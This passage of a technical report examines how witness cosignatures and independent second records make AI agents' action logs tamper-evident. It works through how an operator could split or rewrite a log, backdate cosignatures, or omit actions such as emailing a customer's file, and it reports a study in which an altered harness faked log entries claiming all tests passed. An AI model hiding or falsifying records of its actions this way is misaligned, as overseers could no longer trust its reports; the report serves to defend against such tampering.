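The dates on the cosignatures also help expose a rewritten log. An honest witness that first sees the rewritten log in September will date its cosignature September. If the customer's lawyer insists on a full quorum of cosignatures dated June, the retailer needs eight witnesses willing to backdate, regardless of how many saw the original. The dates don't help against a planned split, because both versions then have genuine June dates.

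### Safety against availability

A larger quorum makes collusion harder but allows fewer witnesses to be offline. The table shows three quorum sizes for ten witnesses. A late rewrite is one the retailer attempts after every honest witness has seen the original. The last column is calculated by assuming that each witness is online 99% of the time and that outages are independent. Assuming independence is optimistic because several witnesses can fail for the same reason.

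| Quorum | Colluders needed for a planned split | Colluders needed for a late rewrite | Absent witnesses tolerated | Time per year without a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Under a second |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | About 1 hour |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | About 35 days |

Each extra signature in the quorum adds two to the number of colluders needed for a planned split and reduces the number of witnesses who can be absent by one. Raising the quorum from six to eight therefore makes a split much harder, while adding about an hour of downtime a year. Raising it from eight to ten adds much more downtime and lets any one witness stop the retailer's agent.

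Dishonest witnesses can use that power deliberately. In a message to the Sigsum mailing list in November 2023, Möller considered dishonest witnesses that might either sign both versions of a log or refuse to sign at all. To survive refusals, the honest witnesses must be able to form a quorum by themselves, so Q can be at most N − F. To prevent a split, 2Q must be at least N + F + 1. Both conditions can hold only if

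N ≥ 3F + 1

With ten witnesses, the retailer can cope with three dishonest ones by choosing a quorum of seven.

Möller also gives an example of how misleading a quorum can look. A rule that requires signatures from five of eight witnesses is safe only if at least seven are honest, not five as someone might assume. With six honest witnesses, the two dishonest ones can sign both logs while the honest ones split three and three, so each log gets five signatures.

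A group needs at least four witnesses if one can be absent without weakening the protection against a dishonest one. Rudberg shows a Sigsum test policy that requires two out of three witnesses, which its developers chose for reasonable reliability. Under that rule, a single colluding witness is enough to split a log. Requiring all three would prevent this, but a single outage would then leave the log without enough signatures. Sigsum's first production policy also has only three witnesses, so the same tradeoff applies.

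Each additional witness adds some data to each checkpoint. Eight signatures take 512 bytes in the older cosignature format and about 19 kilobytes in the format designed to withstand quantum computers. For the retailer's 200 daily checkpoints, the larger signatures total just under 4 megabytes a day.

Syta and colleagues found that collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Their CoSi protocol combines the signatures into one, typically under 100 bytes, and took about two seconds with 8,000 witnesses in a test with simulated network delays. A group of more than 3,000 could withstand 1,000 colluders. CoSi makes a group that size technically feasible, but a retailer would have trouble finding 3,000 independent organisations willing to watch its refund log.

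A high quorum can also lock out an honest operator after an accident. Suppose the retailer restores a server from a bad backup and signs two different 12-entry checkpoints. Five witnesses accept one and five accept the other. Neither version can reach eight cosignatures because the honest witnesses won't switch to the other version, so the log can never grow again.

In the IETF draft, a certificate issuer in this position moves to a new log, and everybody treats the failure as an incident. The draft also recommends limiting which new logs browsers will accept. An action log needs a similar rule, or the retailer could stage a failure whenever it wanted to abandon a log with an awkward history. The retailer should have to explain the failure, preserve both versions and get its auditor's agreement before verifiers accept the new log's name.

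### Uptime and delay

Meiklejohn and colleagues also worked out how often witnesses have to be online. If each is online for a fraction U of the time, about U × N are available at any moment. Up to F of those may be colluders that ignore requests, and the rest must still make a quorum:

U × N − F ≥ Q, or U ≥ (Q + F)/N

With 15 witnesses and two possible colluders, the smallest quorum that prevents a split is nine. The required uptime is then (9 + 2)/15, or 73%. With the minimum of 3F + 1 witnesses for F possible colluders and a quorum of 2F + 1, the requirement rises to 100%, which Meiklejohn and colleagues consider unrealistic. An operator therefore needs more witnesses than the minimum, or reason to expect fewer colluders.

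Their theorem guarantees only that a new checkpoint will eventually get through. If the witnesses' outages are independent, about one attempt in four would fail at 73% uptime because fewer than nine of the 13 honest witnesses would be online. At 95% uptime, only about one in 3,500 would fail. An agent that waits for cosignatures before it acts needs witnesses with much higher uptime than the theorem requires.

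The delays that Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated also show this. One of their three settings imitated Certificate Transparency, another imitated a directory of users' encryption keys, and the "aggressive" one had few witnesses serving many kinds of log.

| Setting | Witnesses | Colluders assumed | Quorum | Uptime required | Uptime simulated | Time to reach a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
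| Aggressive | 25 | 6 | 16 | 88% | 90% | 3.06 s |
| Key directory | 97 | 12 | 55 | 69% | 85% | 0.30 s |
| Certificates | 25 | 3 | 15 | 72% | 99% | 0.48 s |

The aggressive setting was slow because its uptime was barely above the minimum. The key directory's witnesses were individually less reliable, but there were so many that enough were nearly always online. Its 0.30 seconds is simply the time that three messages take. (Meiklejohn and colleagues don't explain why the certificate setting took longer.)

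Collecting the signatures took verifiers another 0.2 seconds, but witnesses that had missed some updates held different checkpoints. In the aggressive setting, verifiers had to ask each witness for its last 16 checkpoints to find one signed by a quorum for even half of the logs. The C2SP protocol avoids this search.

Ordinary log software may add more delay than the witnesses do. By default, Tessera, a library for building such logs, publishes a checkpoint every ten seconds and waits up to five seconds for witnesses to reply, according to Debian's *append_lifecycle.go*. An agent that waits for witnesses to cosign its entry could pause for about 15 seconds. If that is too slow, the retailer can shorten the ten-second interval.

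Before choosing a quorum, an operator should measure how reliable its witnesses are. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* is a small public service that sends a witness a test checkpoint and checks that the witness returns a fresh, valid signature. It always sends the same one-entry checkpoint, so a witness that had lost its record of earlier checkpoints would still pass. A company that wants its agent to wait for witness signatures would probably need a formal service agreement, which transparency.dev invites operators to discuss.

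### When too few witnesses answer

Suppose the agent is about to email the customer's file outside the company. The harness has written the entry and asked all ten witnesses to sign, but only seven of the required eight have replied. The harness can wait for an eighth signature before sending the email, or send it now and collect the signature later. If it sends the email now, the entry is in the rewrite window as far as the verifier can tell, because a verifier who requires eight cosignatures will not accept a checkpoint with seven.

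Seven cosignatures still do a lot to prevent a rewrite. By the formula above, with Q = 8 and N = 10, the number of colluders needed depends on how many witnesses have already signed:

| Witnesses that have signed | 0–2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders needed to replace the entry | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Once three witnesses have signed one version, only seven are left that could honestly sign a different one, which is too few for a quorum. Acting with seven cosignatures is therefore much safer than acting with none, so the harness should request cosignatures even when it knows it can't reach a quorum.

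Whether the agent waits should depend on the action. If it is looking up the refund rules, a delay annoys the customer and protects very little, so the agent can carry on and let the entries accumulate until the witnesses return. The operator should cap how many entries may accumulate and for how long. The agent should wait before it emails a customer's file or pays out money. If a quorum hasn't signed after a few minutes, the harness can pass the decision to a person.

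Syta and colleagues suggest a similar fallback for software updates. A device could require cosignatures from half the witnesses before it installs an update automatically, but accept few or none when its owner unlocks it and starts the update by hand. This keeps the device usable if many witnesses fail. It also deters witnesses from extorting the manufacturer, since refusing to sign would cause only a minor inconvenience. For the retailer's agent, a supervisor could approve the email with only seven cosignatures, and the log would record the supervisor's name and which witnesses were missing.

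Syta and colleagues also note that when most witnesses seem unreachable, the operator's own connection may be at fault. The agent should then probably stop all outside actions until somebody has checked the network.

A dishonest operator can exploit any exception. The retailer can create a shortage of signatures by not contacting the witnesses and then claim that they were down. An independent record of the witnesses' uptime would make that claim riskier, though it couldn't show whether the retailer's own connection had failed.

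The contract should therefore list the actions that always require a quorum of cosignatures before the agent proceeds, and a verifier should check the times. If the recipient's mail server received the file at 14:02 and the eighth cosignature is from 14:05, the agent didn't wait. The retailer then has to produce the supervisor's approval or explain why there isn't one.

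## When witnesses collude or fail together

With ten witnesses and a quorum of eight, the retailer needs six colluding witnesses to show two people different logs, and eight to replace a log that every honest witness has already signed. These thresholds help only if colluding witnesses are hard to get. Sigsum's designers assume an attacker who controls the log, the signer's key and "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses, as Möller writes on a poster about the system. The retailer might not have to persuade six people to get six witnesses, so that number may be easier to reach than it sounds.

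### How an operator gets its colluders

The easiest way for an operator to get witnesses that will collude is to appoint them itself. It can run every witness, as Coproduct suggests for guarding against intruders, and a dishonest operator could also register ten keys under ten company names. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording evidence about AI systems' decisions, doesn't treat different keys as proof of independence, because one party can hold many keys. A record counts as witnessed only if the verifier's own policy accepts the witness as independent of the producer, so someone on the verifier's side has to find out who owns the companies behind the keys.

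A less obvious problem is that a witness may have to run for years, and the operator is the natural party to pay for it. A fee doesn't turn a witness into a colluder, but a witness with one large client has a reason to accommodate it. Outright bribery is also possible. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) examines a scheme in which registrars hold shares of a secret, and warns that they could pool their shares without leaving a trace. Citing research on bribery, it adds that they could organise and pay for this without having to trust one another. Witnesses who took a bribe would run a greater risk than the registrars, because they would have to sign two contradictory checkpoints, and anyone who later obtained both could prove they had done so.

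Honest witnesses can also fail together. Google's witnesses, listed on transparency.dev, run on Google Cloud and belong to the team that maintains Google's certificate logs and Tessera, the library for building logs. IPng Networks uses Omniwitness, which is from the same software family as Google's witnesses. The Geomys witness uses different software, but it runs in the same process as the company's test certificate logs, on the machine that hosts its production logs. All three operators get their lists of logs from the Witness Network.

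These are mostly test services, and nobody designed them to form a quorum. But a retailer looking for witnesses in late 2026 would be choosing among services like these. If a popular witness program failed to store a checkpoint before signing the next one, the retailer could get every witness that used it to sign two conflicting histories without their owners knowing. Google also builds AI agents, so its witness wouldn't be an outside witness for the logs of Google's own agents.

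A court order could apply to every witness in one country and forbid them to talk about it. Sigsum's three production witnesses are all Swedish and share a parent company. This risk matters most when the operator is a government or does sensitive work for one, since an operator such as a retailer can't issue court orders.

### What shared control does to the odds

*Witnessd* (2026), which combines several kinds of evidence about how a document was made, defines two components as independent if no single party controls both, no shared secret can compromise both, no common vulnerability affects both, and compromising one doesn't make it easier to compromise the other.

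Suppose that each of the ten witnesses has a 5% chance of being compromised, by bribery or by theft, and that they are independent in this sense. The chance that exactly j of them fall is

C(10, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j witnesses from ten. Adding this up for six or more gives 0.0000028, or about 3 in a million.

Now suppose that six of the ten witnesses have the same administrator, who has a 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker who compromises the administrator controls all six, so the chance of at least six witnesses being compromised is at least 5%. That is about 18,000 times higher than if each of the ten had an independent 5% chance. The list of witnesses doesn't reveal the shared administrator, because it still has ten names and ten keys.

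Smaller groups matter too. In this table, one group of witnesses falls only if its administrator does, and the others remain independent.

| Witnesses under one administrator | Chance that at least six of ten fall |
|---|---|
| 1 (all independent) | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 5% |

Each additional witness under the same administrator, up to four, makes a successful split roughly seven to ten times more likely. Rewriting the log after all ten witnesses have signed the original takes eight colluders, so the chance of success is about 0.07% even when six witnesses are under one administrator.

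Shared software is harder to model, because a flaw may or may not affect everybody. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of AI agents, uses a standard method for a similar problem, in which several language models judge the same piece of work. With probability ρ all the judges behave identically, and otherwise they are independent. Applied to the ten witnesses, the chance that at least six fall is

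0.05ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.0000028

Even if ρ is only 1%, this is about 1 in 2,000 (0.05%), or 180 times the figure if failures were independent. *AgentCity* concludes that wrongly assuming independence reduces its safety margin but isn't catastrophic. That may be fair for judges, who often make mistakes on their own. For witnesses, the risk from independent failures is so small that nearly all the danger comes from shared causes. Adding more witnesses doesn't reduce the shared risk, which would still be 0.05% with three thousand of them.

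The 5% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often witnesses are compromised. The comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### The Ronin bridge

In March 2022 thieves stole over 600 million dollars in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which carried money between Ethereum and Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of these, so an attacker who took over the whole company should still have been one signature short.

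Sky Mavis explained where the fifth signature came from in Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). In November 2021, the company had more users than it could handle and asked the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO ran another validator and allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so Sky Mavis effectively kept control of five of the nine keys for months. The thieves compromised a Sky Mavis employee, reached the company's four validators, and then used the leftover permission to get the DAO's signature.

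According to Sky Mavis's first notice, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company settled for a low threshold of five signatures because some validators had fallen behind or got stuck. An operator with unreliable witnesses might do the same. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight after the theft. In a later update, it blamed the small number of validators, which seems only partly right, because even a hundred validators wouldn't have helped if Sky Mavis could have signed for a quorum of them.

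The main lesson for log witnesses is that a list of keys doesn't show who can use them. The thieves didn't need the DAO's staff to make a mistake in March, because they could use signing access the DAO had granted earlier as a favour. A verifier should ask each witness who else can make it sign, and ask again every year or so.

The case is less informative about dishonest operators, because Sky Mavis was the victim. The validators also approved payments, so five signatures were enough to move the money, whereas forged cosignatures do no harm until somebody relies on the log. Missing money also gets noticed, and Sky Mavis discovered the theft after six days because a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A doctored log would give the retailer's customer no such warning.

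### The DigiCert log key

The second case involves a log's key rather than a witness's. DigiCert, a company that issues web certificates, ran several Certificate Transparency logs. On 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the systems behind one of them, CT2, through recently disclosed flaws in Salt, a program for managing many servers.

Rowley (2020), a DigiCert executive, first announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attacker had compromised the log's signing key. A few hours later, Rowley explained that the announcement was a precaution. The attacker could have requested the key but had made no effort to hide, and seemed not to realise the key was within reach. DigiCert had no proof either way and decided to assume the key was compromised. The company's public statement, *Moving forward* (DigiCert, 2020), was milder, saying that somebody might have obtained the key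 but that DigiCert didn't believe anyone had misused it.

Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting new certificates that relied on DigiCert's CT2 log to meet its logging rules. O'Brien (2020) explains in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it can't tell accidental misbehaviour from deliberate. Chrome could be this strict because it already required signed promises from more than one log. Every certificate that relied on CT2 for embedded promises also had at least one promise from another working log, and DigiCert's three other logs ran on separate systems.

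ITPro's *Hackers leverage Saltbox flaw to breach LineageOS, Ghost and DigiCert servers* (2020) reports that attackers used the same flaws against LineageOS, which makes a version of Android, and the publishing platform Ghost. Ghost dated its break-in to about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 3 May, within about half an hour of DigiCert's. These organisations had different owners and did different work, but they used the same management software. If three of the retailer's witnesses had used it that weekend, a verifier would have had to count all three as possible colluders.

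There is no evidence that anybody forged a log entry with the CT2 key, and a single exposed key isn't collusion. DigiCert could also recover more easily than a witness could, because Rowley could point to the last tree head (the certificate logs' name for a checkpoint) signed before the break-in and treat everything after it as suspect. Misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect, according to Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, because witnesses don't keep a history of the checkpoints they signed.

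A thief with a witness's key can also put any date on a cosignature. After such a theft, the date on an old cosignature no longer proves when it was made, so a verifier can rely only on copies that someone else held before the theft. Syta and colleagues recommend that witnesses publish everything they sign, which would let outsiders make those copies.

### Who keeps the list of witnesses

An operator that controls the list of witnesses doesn't need to corrupt any of them, because it can create its own. If a customer checks the log on the retailer's website, the website can use ten witnesses that the retailer has just created. In CoSi's basic design, the authority defines and publishes its own group of witnesses. This is less of a concern for web certificates, because a browser maker ships the list and can reject a bad one, but action logs have no equivalent party.

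Sigsum had a version of this problem when the party whose signatures users were checking also supplied the rules for the check. To verify release 1.2.1 of the encryption tool age, users copied the list of witnesses and the quorum from its developers' instructions. To verify inetutils 2.6, they downloaded the rules from the GNU project's site. With the named policies that Rudberg describes, the rules come with the verification tool, and the user types only a policy's name.

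The retailer's contract could likewise name a policy that a regulator or an industry group maintains. The customer should get the verification tool from someone other than the retailer, since anyone who compiles the tool can change the policies inside it. Sigsum also lets the signer's public key file include a policy's name, which is convenient, but a verifier who suspects the signer should check that the name is the expected one.

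Browsers leave less of the choice to the parties they check. Mozilla requires promises from two separate log operators for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and three promises for longer ones (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). It recognises the logs on the list used by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so a bad decision about that list can affect both browsers. A shared list of witnesses for AI action logs would have the same weakness, but at least the AI operators would not control it.

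### Large groups and unfriendly witnesses

CoSi makes it practical to use far more witnesses than a retailer could comfortably bribe. It arranges them in a tree, with the operator at the top, and collects their signatures in four steps:

1. The operator announces a new round, and the message passes down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a secret random number and computes a public value from it. The witnesses multiply these values together on the way up.
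3. The operator hashes the combined value with the statement to be signed and sends the result down as a challenge.
4. Each witness uses its key and its secret number to answer the challenge. The witnesses add up the answers on the way back, which produces one signature for the whole group.

Anyone can check this signature against the product of the witnesses' public keys. If some witnesses are missing, the signature identifies them, and the verifier leaves their keys out of the product.

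CoSi's two-second time came from a test with 8,192 witness programs running on 32 computers, 256 on each. Sharing computers probably slowed the system down, so the speed is credible. But the experiment didn't test whether the witnesses were independent, and whoever administered the 32 computers could have controlled every witness.

A large group of witnesses also can't be open to everybody. Syta and colleagues warn that an attacker could join under thousands of invented names (a Sybil attack). They suggest recruiting existing organisations, such as the operators of the more than 1,000 top-level internet domains, or a country's banks.

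One proposed protection against coercion is to divide the witnesses by region and require a quorum in a minimum number of regions. If there are three regions and any two are enough, a government that controls every witness in the second region can help the retailer split its log, because the first and second regions can sign one version while the second and third sign the other. With four regions and three required, any two valid checkpoints share at least two regions, so one captured region isn't enough to split the log. It also can't stop the log by refusing to sign, because the other three regions are enough.

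The retailer's adversaries might make better witnesses than a thousand strangers. A consumer association, a competitor or an insurer has little reason to help the retailer hide a leak. Syta and colleagues suggest something similar for certificates, with rival issuers cosigning each other's certificates. If every verifier insists on a signature from the consumer association, the retailer can't split its log without the association's help, even if it owns the other nine witnesses.

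The association could then stop the retailer's agent by going offline, whether by accident or during a dispute. Naming three adverse witnesses and requiring two of them is safer. Any two quorums then share at least one adverse witness, and one of the three can be absent. Rivals don't always have opposing interests, though. AI companies that witness one another's logs might all prefer that nobody's agent gets caught, and they could easily agree to sign whatever the others submit.

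### Hardware that restrains a witness's owner

Even a witness owned by the retailer's friends could be useful if they couldn't make it sign a false checkpoint. The ArmoredWitness devices protect their keys with custom hardware, and Transparency.dev's post describes a way to do something similar on rented computers.

The witness's key stays in Google Cloud's key service, which lets only a program with an approved hash use it. An AMD processor isolates the running program, and AMD and Google vouch for its identity through remote attestation. An automatic process publishes the cloud's access records and settings so that outsiders can check whether the owner has loosened the rules. A bribed owner would have to defeat the hardware or change the settings in public.

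This moves the trust to AMD and Google Cloud. The post argues that people probably trust those companies' practices more than a witness owner's, which seems right for one witness. But if all ten witnesses used the same arrangement, one flaw in the processor or the cloud could affect them all. The witness's record of the last checkpoint is another weak point, because it is kept in cloud storage outside the protected program. If someone got past the access rules and restored an old version, the correct program would sign a conflicting log.

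France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology in general has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds significant protection as one layer among several. The witness in the post was a prototype. It would make sense to protect some of the retailer's witnesses with confidential computing, preferably using processors from different makers.

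### Letting the hash choose the signers

Haber and Stornetta proposed taking the choice of signers away from the person who wants the signatures. The document's hash goes into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short input into a long, random-looking output. A shared rule converts that output into k names from a public directory. The author has to get dated signatures from those k people, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they were the right ones.

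For an action log, the root of each checkpoint could pick the signers. Suppose the retailer rewrites its log in September and wants signatures dated June. It needs all k signers to lie. If they won't, it can change a detail in the log, get a different root and draw again. If a fraction ε of the directory is friendly, each draw succeeds with probability εᵏ, so the expected number of tries is

(1/ε)ᵏ

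Haber and Stornetta thought that a forger would also struggle to find a plausible document with a convenient hash. The retailer wouldn't, because it writes the entries itself. If each entry contains a random string to stop outsiders from guessing its content, the retailer can keep changing that string to look for a convenient hash without making the entry less plausible.

Each try is also fast. An RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. The table gives the expected time on one such card if each try takes one hash. The last column gives how many signers would force the retailer to make at least 2⁸⁰ tries, or about 10²⁴.

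| Friendly share of the directory | 8 signers | 20 signers | 40 signers | Signers needed for 2⁸⁰ tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 seconds | 114 years | Longer than the age of the universe | 25 |
| 50% | Under a microsecond | 0.00004 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 |
| 90% | Under a microsecond | Under a microsecond | Under a microsecond | 527 |

With eight signers, the search takes almost no computation. An AI company could also use far more than one card. Nvidia's H200, a chip made for AI, is slower than the gaming card at 15.1 billion hashes a second, but a large data centre might have 100,000 of them. If half the directory is friendly, the search with 60 signers would take the gaming card 1.3 years and the data centre 13 minutes. With 80 signers, it would take the data centre about 25 years.

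The times are somewhat too short because a real attempt takes more than one hash. In a log of a million entries, changing the last entry means recomputing about 20 hashes and then running the generator. If half the witnesses in the directory are friendly to the operator, this increases the work by about as much as requiring five more signers would.

Allowing for absent signers helps the retailer much more. If a verifier accepts any 16 signatures out of 20 and half the people in the directory would collude, the expected number of tries falls from about a million to 169. Haber and Stornetta recognized that such a rule would need a larger k. They also considered a directory in which 90% of people are corruptible, and thought the necessary k wouldn't be prohibitive. To withstand an attack with today's hardware, k would need to be around 500. That is a lot of signatures to collect one by one,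 though CoSi could combine them.

Random signers are also poor at catching a planned split, because the two versions have different roots and so draw different people. If a directory has 1,000 names, half of them friendly to the retailer, and each checkpoint draws 80 signers, about 40 honest people sign the auditor's version. The customer's version draws another 80, and there is about a 1 in 30 chance that none of the 40 honest signers is among them. The retailer therefore needs about 30 tries to find a version that no honest signer will recognise as a conflict. Random signers would work best as an extra check on dates, alongside a fixed group of witnesses that keeps track of the log.

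### What total collusion cannot undo

In the worst case, all ten witnesses belong to the retailer. In September, the retailer removes the email from its log, has the witnesses sign the new version, and has them backdate their signatures to June. The new log passes every check in the verification tool.

The customer still has the agent's June reply, with a checkpoint covering the first seven entries, including the email. The retailer has signed both that checkpoint and the new log, and no consistency proof can connect them.

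Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, describe the formal version of this result. Other researchers had proved that, in logs of this kind, every violation leaves evidence that identifies the guilty party, and nobody can feasibly fabricate such evidence against an honest party. Somebody must still have kept the evidence. Hof and Carle's system for software updates makes that more likely by submitting the log's root to a second log run by somebody else.

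If the old checkpoint has cosignatures too, it is also evidence against the witnesses. With a quorum of eight out of ten, at least six must have signed both histories. They could claim that their keys were stolen, and DigiCert's experience shows that a key's owner may not know about the theft. But six such claims about the same log would be hard to believe unless the witnesses had something in common.

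The two checkpoints don't show which history is true. The customer's mail provider may be able to show that the reply arrived in June, and that would settle which version came first. If the retailer sent a checkpoint with every reply, it can't know which customers kept theirs.

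## Catching actions that never reach the log

The measures described so far protect only entries that reach the log. Suppose the retailer has programmed its harness to skip emails to outside addresses, so it writes seven entries for the agent's eight actions. Ten honest witnesses all cosign the seven-entry checkpoint. The email is missing, but every later proof and cosignature passes without anyone colluding, because there has only ever been one version of the log.

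Actions can also go missing from the log by accident. In July 2025 Zack Korman asked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, to summarise a document without linking to it. The customer's audit log did not record that Copilot had opened the file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers, whose older logs may still have gaps.

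Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, saying that Copilot did produce an audit event but left out the details of the file. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes failures of coverage (no entry for the action) from failures of fidelity (an entry with too little detail to reconstruct it). Somebody trying to find out from the log who opened a particular file would be unable to do so in either case.

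### Why the operator's log cannot prove that it is complete

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao proves that a log alone can't reveal the actions left out of it. Zhao's model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and its operating team, keeps its own log, signed or unsigned. It can leave actions out but never records one that didn't happen. An independent writer, outside the audited party's control, accurately records whatever passes through it.

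A *world* is one possible history of the period and all the records it left. A verifier applies a fixed rule to the records and judges a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it judges a claim supported only when the claim is true and contradicted only when it is false.

Take the claim that the retailer's log contains every action of the refund run, and compare two worlds:

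| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Seven actions | Eight actions, including the email of the customer's file |
| Action log | Seven entries | The same seven entries |
| Checkpoint and cosignatures | Size 7, root R | The same |
| "The log is complete" | True | False |
| An outside mail service's record | One email, the reply | Two emails |

Write R(w) for the records that the rule reads in world w, and f for the rule. If the rule reads only the log and its cosignatures, then R(w₁) = R(w₂), so

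f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))

"Supported" would be wrong in world 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

An old checkpoint can expose a rewritten log, but not a log that left out the email from the start, because the email never affected any hash. This is true however early the operator made the checkpoint and however many witnesses signed it.

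Zhao's general result is that a sound rule can never return "supported" if, in every world where the claim is true, adding one unrecorded action could make it false without changing the independent records. This condition always holds when the audited party wrote all the records, and also when an outside record covers only some of the routes an agent could take. For example, if the retailer's agent has a web browser, it could send the file through a webmail site, so a complete record from the company's usual mail service would still not support a claim about all emails.

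A single email in the outside record is enough to refute the claim if the agent certainly sent it and the log doesn't contain it.

In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Its log is signed, hash-chained and passes verification. All the firm's external email also goes through a mail gateway that keeps its own record. The gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the log shows only three.

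People also use the account, so the fourth email doesn't prove that an entry is missing. An employee may have sent it, the agent may have sent it by a route that its harness didn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. The firm could have avoided the doubt by giving the agent an account that nobody else could use.

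Approvals have the same weakness. If only the harness records that a supervisor approved the refund, the same records could exist even if the supervisor never approved it. In Zhao's example, a separate authorisation server records each approval along with the recipient and the attachment's hash. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, which is enough to contradict the claim that a person approves every external email.

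This conclusion depends on the server's log being complete. For another email, the firm has lost an hour of that log in a storage migration, so the verdict is "undecidable" and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing. That is fair if the firm is honest, but a dishonest firm could deliberately delete the hour that would expose it. A contract should therefore treat a lost record like a missing log entry and count it against whoever had to keep it.

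The model assumes that operators don't invent log entries, but real operators do. An entry therefore no longer proves that the action happened, and the log still can't show whether actions are missing, because invented entries only add to the possible histories that would produce the same log. The model also assumes that the witnesses are independent of the operator. In the example, the gateway and the authorisation server belong to other teams in the same firm. They are independent of the team that runs the agent, which may be enough for an internal investigation, but a customer who suspects the whole firm has to treat all three records as the operator's.

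### What existing harnesses record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None of them keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, which the framework writes itself, and the other 13 don't have even that.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no independent record in any framework. It agreed with 15 of the 16 judgements and gave partial credit on the other. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. Still, an independent record would be hard to overlook in source code, and the finding fits how these programs work.

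Dai and colleagues then tested a hash chain with a dishonest harness. They added the chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered aider to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was bound to, because it covers whatever the harness gives it. People who sell signed logs don't always mention this limitation.

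They also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model makes several at once, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model again, but saves neither the calls nor the rejection. It also drops calls that contain an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, 37 of which were missing from the logs. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these, so most were attempts rather than completed actions. An investigator would still want to know if an agent had tried to email a customer's file and failed.

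A careful reader of the log is unlikely to notice such changes. Dai and colleagues made 115 copies of logs, each with one alteration, and mixed them with the originals. They then showed the logs, one at a time, to three language models and a panel of 20 people.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Untouched logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
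| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Omissions were even harder to detect. When the researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful, neither could tell the logs with a missing reply from the honest ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

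### Comparing the log with a second record

*Hearsay* addresses this problem by having a party other than the harness keep a separate record of what the agent does. A harness can write anything in its log, but to get any work done it has to call the model and act on the computer around it. Dai and colleagues recorded both the calls and the actions. A proxy, a program that passes messages along, copied every request to the model and every reply. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent worked, recorded each program that started, how it ended and each file that changed. They call this second record the ledger.

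An automatic check then compares the log with the ledger in both directions:

1. It splits each into units, such as one message from the model, one tool call or one tool result.
2. It reports any unit that is in the ledger but not in the log. These are omissions.
3. It reports any unit that is in the log but not in the ledger. These are inventions or altered entries.
4. It ignores a short list of things that a harness legitimately writes for itself, such as a note that the run has ended.

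In the refund run, the model's request to email the customer's file would pass through the proxy. The check would find the request in the ledger but not in the log, and would report an omission.

The researchers tested this on coding tasks of up to seven minutes, under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Test | False or altered logs | Reported | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 | 28 | 0 of 28 |
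| Logs used to develop the rules | 115 | 98 | Not measured |
| New logs, with a DeepSeek model | 115 | 109 | 37 of 115, or 1 with wider exemptions |
| New logs, with GPT-5.5 and all rules fixed first | 66 | 64 | 0 of 84 |

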